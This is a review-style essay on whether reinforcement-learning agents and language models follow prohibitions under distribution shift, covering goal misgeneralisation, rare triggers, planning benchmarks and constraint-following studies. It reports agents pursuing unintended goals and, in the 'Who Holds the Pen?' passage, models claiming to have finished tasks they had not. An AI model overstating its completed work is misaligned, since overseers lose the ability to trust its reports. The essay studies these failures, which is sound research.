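An agent that walks steadily through the hazard at f2 has a different problem from one that gets stuck against a wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for goals. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the reward it trained on. An agent that no longer does anything sensible has a capability failure.

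Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. They also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, so it seems to have learned to move right rather than to go to the wall.

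In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had been a good way to get reward in training, and it's an easier objective to learn because the agent finds keys more often than it opens chests.

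These experiments provide direct evidence about goals but only indirect evidence about prohibitions. A prohibition can have the same problem if the forbidden cells always share some feature, such as being on the left. But the CoinRun agent still avoided obstacles on levels where it missed the coin. During training, the obstacles had appeared in many places and the coin in only one, which suggests that the problem depends on how much a feature varies, regardless of whether the agent should reach or avoid it.

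Appearance can cause the same ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice was arguably not a mistake. Similarly, if all the training hazards are red squares, testing the agent on a blue square is fair only when it has some other way of learning that blue squares are hazards.

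### Triggers that are rare in training

Adding maps that separate the intended rule from the wrong one may not fix this if there are too few of them, because the wrong rule still earns nearly as much. Suppose the hazard is at f2 on 1% of the training maps and at c2 on the rest. A policy that avoids hazards averages 4.02, and one that avoids the left half averages 3.95. If training stops once the average is within 0.1 of the best possible, it may stop at either policy. At 10%, the averages are 4.2 and 3.5, so the wrong policy is no longer within 0.1 of the best.

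Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale returns to between 0 and 1 and suppose that training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. If the maps that distinguish the two goals make up at most a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still be within ε of the best. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but whether it does depends on which policies the network learns most easily.

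They then varied the share of levels that separated the two goals in three maze tasks, including a rebuilt Keys and Chests. In Keys and Chests, and in a task where cheese was usually in one corner, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. No single percentage seems safe across tasks. The range of positions also matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

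Another training method searches for levels where the policy has high regret, which is the best possible return minus the policy's own. On the grid with two gaps, the policy that avoids the left half has a regret of 0 when the hazard is at c2 and 7 when it's at f2. This method would therefore place the hazard at f2 more often, and the wrong policy would no longer get almost as much return as the right one.

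This worked well for Abdel Sadek and colleagues when a solver calculated the exact best return on each level. Their strongest version learned the intended goal at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. But that calculation is often impractical. When they estimated the best return from the highest return seen so far, the method did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. Agents rarely did well by chance on the levels with few chests, so the estimates were too low and the method didn't prioritise those levels.

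Regret also depends on the reward being correct in the rare cases. If entering a hazard carried no penalty, a shortcut through it would produce no regret, and this training method would never select maps to correct it.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a grid that controls how often hazards appear. About 94% of its tasks have no lava. When a lava tile does appear, it's red 94% of the time, blue 5% and purple 1%. The agents can't observe the lava directly, because the researchers wanted each kind of mistake to be unrelated to the others. This suits a study of how agents remember past mistakes. A test of whether a policy can apply a prohibition to a rare hazard would need the hazard to be visible, so that the policy has something to reason from.

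### Larger grids and longer plans

Planning problems allow a stricter test of size, because the number of objects can grow from five to fifty without any change in the rules. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained policies on small problems in ten planning domains and tested them on larger ones. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making moves more likely when they lead to better outcomes.

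The network keeps a list of numbers for every object, such as a package or a grid cell. Each of its 30 layers updates an object's numbers based on the objects directly related to it. The policy then scores each possible next state. A model of the problem supplies these states, so the network doesn't have to compute the immediate effect of a move, only whether it helps.

The table gives results for the version that considers every possible next state during training. The researchers ran each policy both by sampling moves from its probabilities and by always taking the most likely move that didn't return to an earlier state.

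| Domain | Training problems | Test problems | Solved with random choice | Solved with most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks, several towers | 4–7 blocks | Up to 20 blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper (moving balls) | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 100% | 100% |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 2–8 floors | Up to 59 floors | 100% | 100% |
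| Delivery | Smaller grids | Larger grids, up to 9 × 9 | 96% | 100% |
| Visitall (visiting cells) | Up to 3 × 3 or 4 × 2 | 4 × 4 to 10 × 10 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward (collecting items) | Grids 3–10 wide | Grids 15–25 wide | 47% | 80% |
| Spanner | Up to 4 nuts | Up to 12 nuts | 68% | 68% |
| Grid (keys and locks) | Smaller problems | Larger problems | 43% | 79% |
| Logistics | Smaller problems | Larger problems | 0% | 36% |

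Size alone clearly doesn't break these policies. The lift policy trained on buildings with at most eight floors and then handled 59.

The last column can make a poor policy look better than it is, because preventing it from revisiting states turns it into a slow search. With a different training algorithm, this method solved 17 of the 22 Logistics problems. On the 15 with known shortest plans, it took 23,839 moves in total, compared with 308 for those plans.

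Ståhlberg and colleagues explain most of the failures by limits on what the network can represent. One limit is distance. Information moves between neighbouring cells by one step per layer, so an agent with 30 layers can't detect an item more than 30 moves away. Opposite corners of an empty grid are 18 moves apart when the grid is 10 cells wide, but 48 apart when it is 25 cells wide, and there the agent may have no information about which way to go. The same limit would affect the alarm rule on a large grid, where an agent might set off the alarm without being able to tell whether it had enough moves left to reach the reset cell. The recurrent Sokoban network can at least gain extra computation by waiting, although it needed longer waits for longer corridors.

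The network also can't recognise some relationships. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. Suppose two otherwise identical cities each have one truck carrying one package. If each package's destination is in its current city, the trucks should drive to the destinations. If the destinations are swapped, the trucks should drive to the airports. In both situations, every package is in a truck in a city that contains some package's destination. The network computes identical numbers for both because passing information between neighbours doesn't keep track of whether that destination belongs to the same package.

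Adding a fact that states whether each package is in the right city raised the share of Logistics problems solved from 36% to 91%. The learning algorithm stayed the same, which is good evidence that the missing relationship caused most of the failures.

Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute the rest to problem complexity. Delivering one package at a time is a simple policy that solves every Logistics problem. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, because it requires choosing which packages to combine on each trip, and no known method does this efficiently for problems of every size. Ordinary training favours short plans, so it pushes the network towards a policy too complicated to represent compactly. When they instead rewarded reaching the goal without going in circles, and kept the added fact, the policy solved all the Logistics test problems.

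Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because finding the shortest plan is also hard in Blocks, where ordinary training solved everything. This surprised Ståhlberg and colleagues.

Spanner is the domain most relevant to rules about irreversible mistakes. An agent walks along a corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and can't go back for spanners it has passed. The network can represent this kind of dead end, but its policies failed on problems with more nuts or spanners than in training. The researchers suspect that training didn't sample enough dead ends. In support of this, a version that stored the policy in a table during training, and so could calculate the exact value of every state, solved all the test problems. A failure that appears only on larger problems may therefore be partly due to situations that were rare in training.

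### Rules in new combinations

A policy may follow two rules separately and still fail when they interact. Suppose the grid in the running example has an extra rule that the agent must not enter water while the alarm is ringing. An agent that has set off the alarm and wants to cross the lava must now go to the reset cell, then the water, then the lava. Neither the lava rule nor the extra rule alone requires a visit to the reset cell. An agent that has stored "visit water before lava" as a reaction would go straight to the water and break the extra rule.

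The number of possible instructions grows quickly with the number of regions. With ten regions that don't overlap, an instruction can name one region to reach and any selection of the other nine to avoid, which makes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 possibilities, even without specifying the order of multiple goals. Training can't cover many such combinations thoroughly, so researchers test whether agents can follow formulas they haven't seen.

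León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on instructions with negation, such as "get something different from mud", and then tested them on similar instructions about new objects. An agent can earn a high reward on such a test just by reaching objects quickly, so the researchers built maps with one rewarded object and one penalised object. A reliable instruction pointed to the rewarded object and a deceptive one to the penalised object. An agent that follows instructions should earn much less when the instruction is deceptive.

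These are the average rewards for negated instructions on their Minecraft-style grid, scaled so that a random walker earns 1:

| Image-processing layers | Training objects | Reliable instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Atari design | 6 | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| Standard Atari design | 20 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| Matched to the grid | 6 | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| Matched to the grid | 20 | 4.40 | 0.14 |

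With six training objects, the Atari design earned more reward on reliable instructions, but it was evidently ignoring them. The matched design divided the image along the borders of the grid cells, so each cell had its own place in the network's output. After training on only six objects, it followed instructions about new ones. This is direct evidence that architecture can determine whether an agent generalises, but a designer can't rely on such an alignment in real camera images.

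The negation in this study is also weaker than a prohibition. Under the formal definition, an agent that steps in mud and later gets wood still counts as having got "something different from mud", even though the training reward penalised stepping in mud. The rule "never touch mud" would be written G ¬mud, and a single step in mud would violate it permanently.

More recent methods handle longer formulas. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these methods on formulas like those in training and on more complex unseen ones. These are the results for LetterWorld, a grid where the agent visits some letters and avoids others. I calculated the "neither" figures from the other two.

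| Method | Familiar formulas: success / violation / neither | Unseen formulas: success / violation / neither |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% / 13% / 28% | 1% / 23% / 76% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% / 7% / 17% | 66% / 10% / 24% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% / 8% / 1% | 79% / 11% / 10% |
| DeepLTL | 83% / 3% / 14% | 70% / 3% / 27% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% / 0% / 2% | 94% / 0% / 6% |

Most of the extra failures on unseen formulas were runs that ended without finishing the task, not violations. DeepLTL's success rate fell by 13 points while its violation rate stayed at 3%. Both rates are needed because the success rate alone would make the agents look less compliant than they were, and the violation rate alone would hide how little LTL2Action achieved.

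Guo and colleagues also tested rules that never expire, such as visiting one letter whenever the agent has visited another. The formulas required the agent to keep visiting the letter that triggered the rule, so it couldn't satisfy them by avoiding that letter. DeepLTL broke a rule in 21% of these runs and GenZ-LTL in 1%. Longer runs offer more chances to fail, which may partly explain the violations.

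GenZ-LTL's success depends on keeping much of the reasoning outside the network. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) explain in *One Subgoal at a Time* that the method translates the formula into an automaton and picks one region to reach next, along with any regions to avoid. Where the sensors allow it, the method merges everything the agent must avoid into a single signal. Avoiding red and blue then gives the network much the same input as avoiding green and yellow, so it doesn't need to have seen each combination before. The method also treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of trading it off against progress.

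This is an effective way to follow unseen formulas, but it's weak evidence that networks reason about interacting rules, because the automaton handles the interactions. A network that receives only the current subgoal also can't choose how to reach it with the next one in mind. A poor choice usually only lengthens the path in LetterWorld, but it could make the rest of the task impossible in Sokoban or Spanner. Other methods give the network more of the formula. For example, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) encodes sequences of requirements and reports better success on unseen instructions than earlier methods.

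### Missing information

Reasoning can't help when two situations look identical to the agent but require different moves. Suppose the agent on the grid with two gaps sees only the cells next to it. At the start, it can't know which gap contains the hazard. It can still obey the rule by walking to f1, checking f2, and turning back if the hazard is there. In that case, reaching the goal takes eight moves. An agent trained with a view of the whole map would have had no reason to learn to check.

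*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) sets up this kind of comparison on 5 × 5 grids with one lava cell. In one version the agent sees the full map, and in the other it uncovers the map through a 3 × 3 view as it moves. The researchers count running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe, which is the right distinction for a prohibition. But the restricted view also requires the agent to explore and remember what it has seen, so a worse result with that view wouldn't show which of these caused it.

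The missing information can also be a definition. Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications*, give the example of an inspection robot told to read a meter. Seeing the meter from a distance may be enough for a routine check, but in an emergency the robot may have to get close. A robot trained on only one definition has to relearn the task when the definition changes, so they supply the current definition as an input. The same problem would arise with a hazard rule if the required distance changed from one cell to two and nobody gave the policy the new number.

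Evidence about prohibitions is scarcest on this question. These studies explain why a policy needs the information and how to provide it, but they don't measure how an agent that has learned a prohibition behaves when a relevant fact is no longer available to it.

### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers often change several of these conditions at once. A larger map usually has longer routes, more hazards and unfamiliar arrangements, so a failure on it could have many causes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend stating exactly which part of the task changed. In their grid experiments and in published benchmarks, no single method did best under every kind of change. None of the earlier studies they selected had tested a change in how the agent observes its environment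 or in how its chosen actions take effect.

A better test would start with pairs of maps that differ in only one respect. The policy should already do well on the first map of each pair. For the grid with two gaps, the changes could be:

| Condition | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The hazard moves from c2 to f2 | The size of the map and how a hazard looks |
| Appearance | The hazard has a colour that training used for hazards only in other places | The position of the hazard |
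| Rare trigger | The share of training maps with a hazard at f2: 10%, 1% or 0.1% | The test maps and the total amount of training |
| Length | Extra cells make both routes longer by the same amount | The two-move difference between the routes |
| Interacting rules | Two rules apply together after training on each separately | The layout and the view |
| Missing information | The agent sees only neighbouring cells | The map, the rules and the agent's memory |

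The two-move difference has to stay the same because a longer detour could make the penalty worth accepting, even for an agent that works out the consequences correctly.

Before running the policy, a planner should confirm that some route reaches the goal, obeys every rule and fits within the time limit. Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' evaluation levels had no solution, so they judged agents against others trained entirely on that kind of level. In tests with missing information, the planner must have the same view as the agent. A planner that sees the whole map would find the four-move route through c2 when the hazard is at f2, but an agent with a restricted view cannot know at the start that this route is safe.

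Each run then has one of four outcomes:

| | Obeyed every rule | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | Lawful success | Unlawful success |
| Didn't reach the goal | Task failure only | Task failure and violation |

If the agent fails, running it again with the hazard replaced by ordinary floor helps explain why. If it can't reach the goal even then, it has trouble navigating the new map. If it goes through f2 whether or not the hazard is there, it is probably following a habit such as avoiding the left half. For a recurrent network, the tester can also hold the agent still for a few steps before its first move. If the agent now finds the lawful route, it needed more time to compute. If it still walks into the hazard, the network may be unable to represent what it needs or may have learned a different rule.

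A policy that passes each test separately may still fail when several changes occur at once. An agent might handle a moved hazard on a small map and a long route with familiar hazards, but fail when a moved hazard is far away. After the single tests, the tester should combine the changes two at a time, again using the planner to check each new map.

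## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning follow planning rules?

The policies in earlier sections learned rules through rewards or received them as formulas or automaton states. A language model, a network that continues a text one piece at a time, can receive the rule in its prompt. When it acts as a policy, its observation is the text so far and its action is the next piece, which may be a single move or part of a whole plan.

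A user can therefore add or reword a rule without retraining the model. The model can also write out its steps before answering. A program can check the finished plan and return a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't.

When a language model writes a plan, physical limits also become rules it can break, because it can write "right" even when there is a wall to the right. Planning benchmarks mostly test rules of this kind. Unlike entering the lava, breaking them gains nothing, because a plan that goes through a wall fails when somebody carries it out.

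Suppose a model reads a description of the grid from the running example and its three rules. It knows the lava rule if it can say whether it may step from b1 to c1 before visiting a3. It states the rule if it writes, while planning, that it has to visit water first. It acts on the rule if its route obeys the rule. A model might state the rule correctly and then lose track of whether its route has passed a3, or it might go along row 3 without considering the lava.

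### What current models can do

Older studies found that language models failed at even simple planning tasks, but the best models no longer do. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the strongest conventional planner. GPT-5 did about as well as the planners, while GPT-3.5 solved none. A validation program checked the plans, so the plans for solved tasks broke none of the domain's rules.

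The models did worse when the task descriptions used meaningless names, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still performed about as well as the strongest planners. Names matter when testing prohibitions, since a model may avoid a cell called "lava" because lava sounds dangerous, even if no rule forbids entering it.

Current models also differ in how well they plan alone. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models that write plans themselves with a system that translates the task into PDDL, a formal planning language, and passes it to a planner. On four sets of tasks from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the system. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with the system it solved every task in three sets and over 90% of the fourth. A high score for the system therefore doesn't show that its model can follow the rules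 unaided.

These studies prompted finished models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models, but neither study isolates its effect on rule following.

### Rewarding attention to constraints

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, trained models by reinforcement learning on the planning tasks themselves. They start from GRPO, a method in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and learns from how they compare. Suppose the model writes eight plans, and a checker gives the two valid ones a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each valid plan a score of +1.73 and each invalid one −0.58, and training makes the valid plans more likely. If all eight plans are invalid, every score is 0 and the checker provides no guidance.

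CARL adds a reward for sensitivity to the constraints. A request might be for a three-day trip from Houston to Fayetteville, without driving and with Asian food. The model writes a plan for the full request. The method then deletes the constraints, leaving only the trip, and calculates how probable the same plan would be under the shorter prompt. The total reward is

reward = task reward + α × KL(with constraints ‖ without constraints)

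KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical. The weight α is 0.001. The model doesn't have to write a second plan, so the extra calculation makes each training step only about 10% slower.

Qi and colleagues tested this on BlocksWorld, the block-stacking puzzle, on TravelPlanner, where the model plans trips that meet a budget and other requirements, and on the planning part of T-Eval, a test of tool use. The T-Eval requests don't list their constraints separately, so GPT-4o rewrote each request without them. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model:

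| Training on the benchmark | BlocksWorld: solved | TravelPlanner: met every constraint | T-Eval: F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 2.2% | 84.2 |
| Imitating correct answers | 14.2% | 8.3% | 83.5 |
| Task reward only | 73.8% | 45.0% | 87.3 |
| Task reward and CARL | 77.2% | 56.1% | 88.1 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker. CARL added 17 solved problems out of 500 in BlocksWorld and 20 out of 180 in TravelPlanner. On its own, the BlocksWorld difference could be due to chance, but CARL also beat training on task reward alone with PPO and with several other models, so the effect is probably real. The effect on T-Eval was very small.

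TravelPlanner is the better test of rule following because a plan can break its constraints and still look like a good trip. Even with CARL, only 59.4% of plans met all the requirements in the traveller's request.

Of two older models in the published results, DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its general reasoning, solved 98.2% of the BlocksWorld problems, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 44.8%. On TravelPlanner, the figures were only 12.2% and 2.2%. Learning to reason carefully about moving blocks evidently didn't carry over to keeping track of a traveller's many requirements. Qwen3-8B did better than DeepSeek-R1 on TravelPlanner after training on 45 TravelPlanner problems, but DeepSeek-R1 didn't get that training, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model is better at following rules in general.

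### Does sensitivity amount to obedience?

The divergence measures how much the constraints change the model's output, but not whether they change it in the right direction. Suppose a model chooses between flying and driving with equal probability when the request doesn't mention driving. Adding "no driving" could have any of these effects:

| Response to "no driving" | Chance of flying | Chance of driving | KL divergence |
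|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly obeys | 90% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Ignores the rule | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Mostly does the opposite | 10% | 90% | 0.37 |

Obeying the rule and doing the opposite earn the same extra reward, and only the checker distinguishes them. A model that would fly 90% of the time anyway gets no extra reward for flying that often under the rule. Because the same network produces the probabilities with and without the rule, training could in principle increase the divergence by making the model drive more when no rule forbids it.

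In practice, sensitivity to the constraints usually seems to help a model follow them. Qi and colleagues' smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned nothing from the task reward because it never produced a valid plan, but with CARL it gradually learned to plan. The benefit was also specific to constraints. When the researchers deleted the goal from the comparison prompt instead of the constraints, accuracy on BlocksWorld fell to 70.4%, worse than with the task reward alone.

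But the sensitivity reward can rise without accuracy improving. In one variant, the researchers measured sensitivity by squared differences. The sensitivity reward rose sharply after about 120 training steps, and the model ended with an accuracy of 0.2%. In the normal version, increasing α to 0.01 also pushed accuracy far below that of training on the task reward alone.

Qi and colleagues also use attribution scores to argue that the model had learned to attend to constraints. They removed parts of the prompt and measured the effect on the output, and found that removing constraints had more effect after CARL than before. CARL rewards something close to this, so the result confirms that training achieved its immediate aim but adds little evidence that the model obeys constraints. The validity of the model's plans is better evidence that it does.

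The model showed little sign of learning to follow rules in general. After training on BlocksWorld, the model completed 21.1% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment, compared with 21.9% before. After training on TravelPlanner, it met every constraint in 1.1% of trips on a harder travel benchmark, compared with 0.2% after training on task reward alone.

A stronger test would change the rule and keep the map, as in the lava experiment proposed earlier, but here only the prompt has to change. On the running grid, a tester could keep the hazard and alarm rules and vary only the lava rule:

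| Lava rule in the prompt | Shortest lawful route from a1 |
|---|---|
| Don't enter lava before visiting water | 8 moves |
| No lava rule | 4 moves, through the lava |
| Don't enter water before visiting lava | 4 moves, through the lava |

The first and third prompts contain the same words in a different order. A model that just reacts to "don't" and "lava" will take the long way round for both, while a model that follows the rule will do so only for the first. The tester should repeat this with invented names for lava and water, so that the model can't rely on the words' usual associations.

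### Following several rules at once

A plan usually has to satisfy many constraints at once. In *MDP-GRPO*, Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding constraints, though in instruction following rather than planning. Each prompt was a request for a piece of writing that meets one to six requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. They trained two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning on 3,000 such prompts and used programs to check each requirement.

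Without this training, fewer than 10% of responses to prompts with four constraints met all of them. With five constraints, about 12% of responses met all of them after ordinary GRPO training, and about 20% did after training with the best variant, which used two of the three changes in the full method.

This steep decline could occur even if the models handled each rule just as well when there were more of them. On the researchers' own test set, Gemma met 68.4% of individual constraints on average after ordinary GRPO. If it had that chance of meeting each of five constraints independently, it would meet all five about 15% of the time (0.684⁵), which is close to the observed figure.

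The reward also tolerates violations, because it is the fraction of constraints that the response meets. Breaking one rule in five still earns 0.8. If all eight responses in a group break the same rule, GRPO sees no difference between them and learns nothing. To fix this, Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues mix in a score that doesn't depend on the rest of the group:

2 × √(number of constraints) × (reward − 0.5)

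A response that breaks one rule in five scores +1.34, and a fully compliant one scores +2.24, so training still encourages the response with the violation, though less strongly. That may be reasonable for a small model that rarely gets everything right. For a prohibition that must always hold, the designer would want any violation to score below zero.

### When the model has read the rule and still breaks it

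*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared putting a rule in the prompt with enforcing it by program, without training any model on the tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text environment with school science experiments, an agent may have to focus on a thermometer before it focuses on the object it is testing. Focusing on the object first can end the episode immediately. This rule, ¬object W thermometer, has the same form as the lava rule.

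An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-flash broke at least one of the tested rules in 70% of ScienceWorld episodes. Adding the rules to its prompt as written lessons did not change that rate. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the lessons lowered the rate from 40% to 39%. When the researchers turned the same rules into an action mask, the rate fell to 0% in ScienceWorld and 1% in WebShop.

As with other masks, the last two figures are little evidence about the model itself. The unchanged 70% is the important result, but it also needs careful interpretation because the rules include practical advice. For example, an agent that breaks the rule against repeating an action that had no effect mostly wastes time.

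The timing of instructions seems to matter. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, static rules in the prompt again had little effect. Showing the agent a message when it tried to break a rule raised its task score by 5.65 points, though some violations continued. Combining the message with the mask raised the score by 8.63 points. The message may help because the agent no longer has to notice that the rule applies.

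Zhao and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, but their experiment shows only that the rule was in the prompt. They didn't ask the agent, just before a violation, whether the action was allowed. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent failed because it didn't know the action was forbidden.

A model's written reasoning can show directly that it has stated a rule. *Rule-Compliant Visual Spatial Planning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a maze with an extra rule for one zone. One model identified the rule correctly in its reasoning, but the example still appears among the failures. Another model, trained to imitate solutions, gave a plausible route but made forbidden moves inside the zone. The paper's proposed method makes the model alternate between moving and checking the rule, and it produced a valid route in this example. One maze can't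 show how common either failure is.

Larger and newer models also miss requirements. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them, without extra training, on 87 tasks from SkillsBench, where agents use tools to produce files and other results. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to extract 509 separate directions from the task materials. The agents satisfied between 79.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 86.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol itself) of these directions.

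Li and colleagues call the remainder the understanding–execution gap, but it counts unmet directions and, as they acknowledge, doesn't measure comprehension. An agent may have misread a direction, forgotten it, or tried to follow it and made a technical error. Many of the directions also describe what the result should contain, so failing to satisfy one is often more like leaving a task unfinished than breaking a prohibition.

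The study shows that an agent's own report is poor evidence of compliance. GPT-5.6 Sol claimed to have completed every task but passed the official tests on 71.3% of them. Across the seven models, the rate of claimed completion exceeded the pass rate by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. An external system that checked the requirements and let the agent repair its mistakes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate to 85.1% and cut its share of unmet directions from 13.6% to 6.3%. The agent could evidently satisfy many of the directions it had missed once the system pointed them out.

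### Finding the first broken rule

A program can follow a written plan step by step and find the first error, which it can't do with a single network output. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, use this to correct models through their prompts. The model writes a plan together with its intermediate steps, such as a list of the moves available from each cell, and a simulator finds the first illegal move. The method then adds one short example to the prompt, giving the correct list of moves for that cell, and continues with other training problems. It ignores everything after the first illegal move because the plan no longer describes a possible situation.

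Most of the experiments used DeepSeek-V3, which is now an old model, so they are informative about kinds of error and not about what current models can do. Each figure is the percentage of 100 test problems:

| Task | Valid before | Successful before | Valid after | Successful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 grid with two rooms | 16% | 0% | 89% | 89% |
| 10 × 10 maze | 3% | 0% | 40% | 21% |
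| Sokoban with one box | 1% | 0% | 46% | 20% |
| BlocksWorld with five blocks | 10% | 10% | 68% | 66% |

"Before" means a plain prompt, and "after" means a prompt with a structured format and corrections from 60 problems. A valid plan contains no illegal moves, and a successful one also reaches the goal. Part of the gain comes from the format, since 40% of plans on the two-room grid were valid with the format and no corrections. Newer models also improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate in the maze rose from 10% to 76%.

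About 2,000 characters of corrections worked better on the two-room grid than 20,000 characters of complete solutions. A complete solution shows that a route works, but the model has to infer why other routes weren't taken. It is similarly hard to infer a prohibition from an agent's route.

In Sokoban, more than half of the valid plans still failed. A legal push can make the level impossible before the first illegal move. Kumar and Cohen suggest that avoiding such traps takes lookahead that corrections to single steps can't fully provide. A planner that searches for the fault, as in the tests of grid-world policies, could supply a correction at the earlier push instead of at the illegal move.

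### Rules that nobody states

Sometimes the prompt leaves a rule out and the model has to discover it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, study text environments with hidden rules. For example, an agent can't hold two objects at once. If it tries, it may see only "Nothing happened" and try the same thing again.

Their system uses two models, an actor that chooses the actions and a thinker that advises it. After every six actions, the thinker reads the history, suggests what hidden rule might explain the failures, and proposes a new plan. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter thinker, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the thinker wrote one piece of advice, and an actor with fixed weights continued the task. The thinker received a reward of 1 if the actor then made progress and 0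 if it didn't.

The average progress score over five environments rose from 27.8 to 46.7 out of 100 with Llama 3 8B as the actor, and from 40.9 to 54.3 with Qwen2.5 7B. The training covered only two of the environments, but scores also rose on BabyAI, a grid world not used in training, from 42.4 to 58.2 for Llama. However, Qwen's score on a set of formal planning problems fell from 25.4 to 20.9.

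The reward depends on the actor's progress, so the thinker can earn it with a useful plan even if its explanation is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that actors repeated themselves less and tried more varied actions with the thinker's help, which could raise scores even if many of the inferred rules were false. Comparing the thinker's written rules with the environment's actual ones would show how many were correct.

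The approach also relies on rule-breaking actions failing harmlessly. An agent can learn that it can't hold two objects by trying to pick up a second one, because the attempt changes nothing. In the running grid example, stepping into the lava too early succeeds like any other move, so a model can't discover the lava rule from failed actions, however well it reasons about them.
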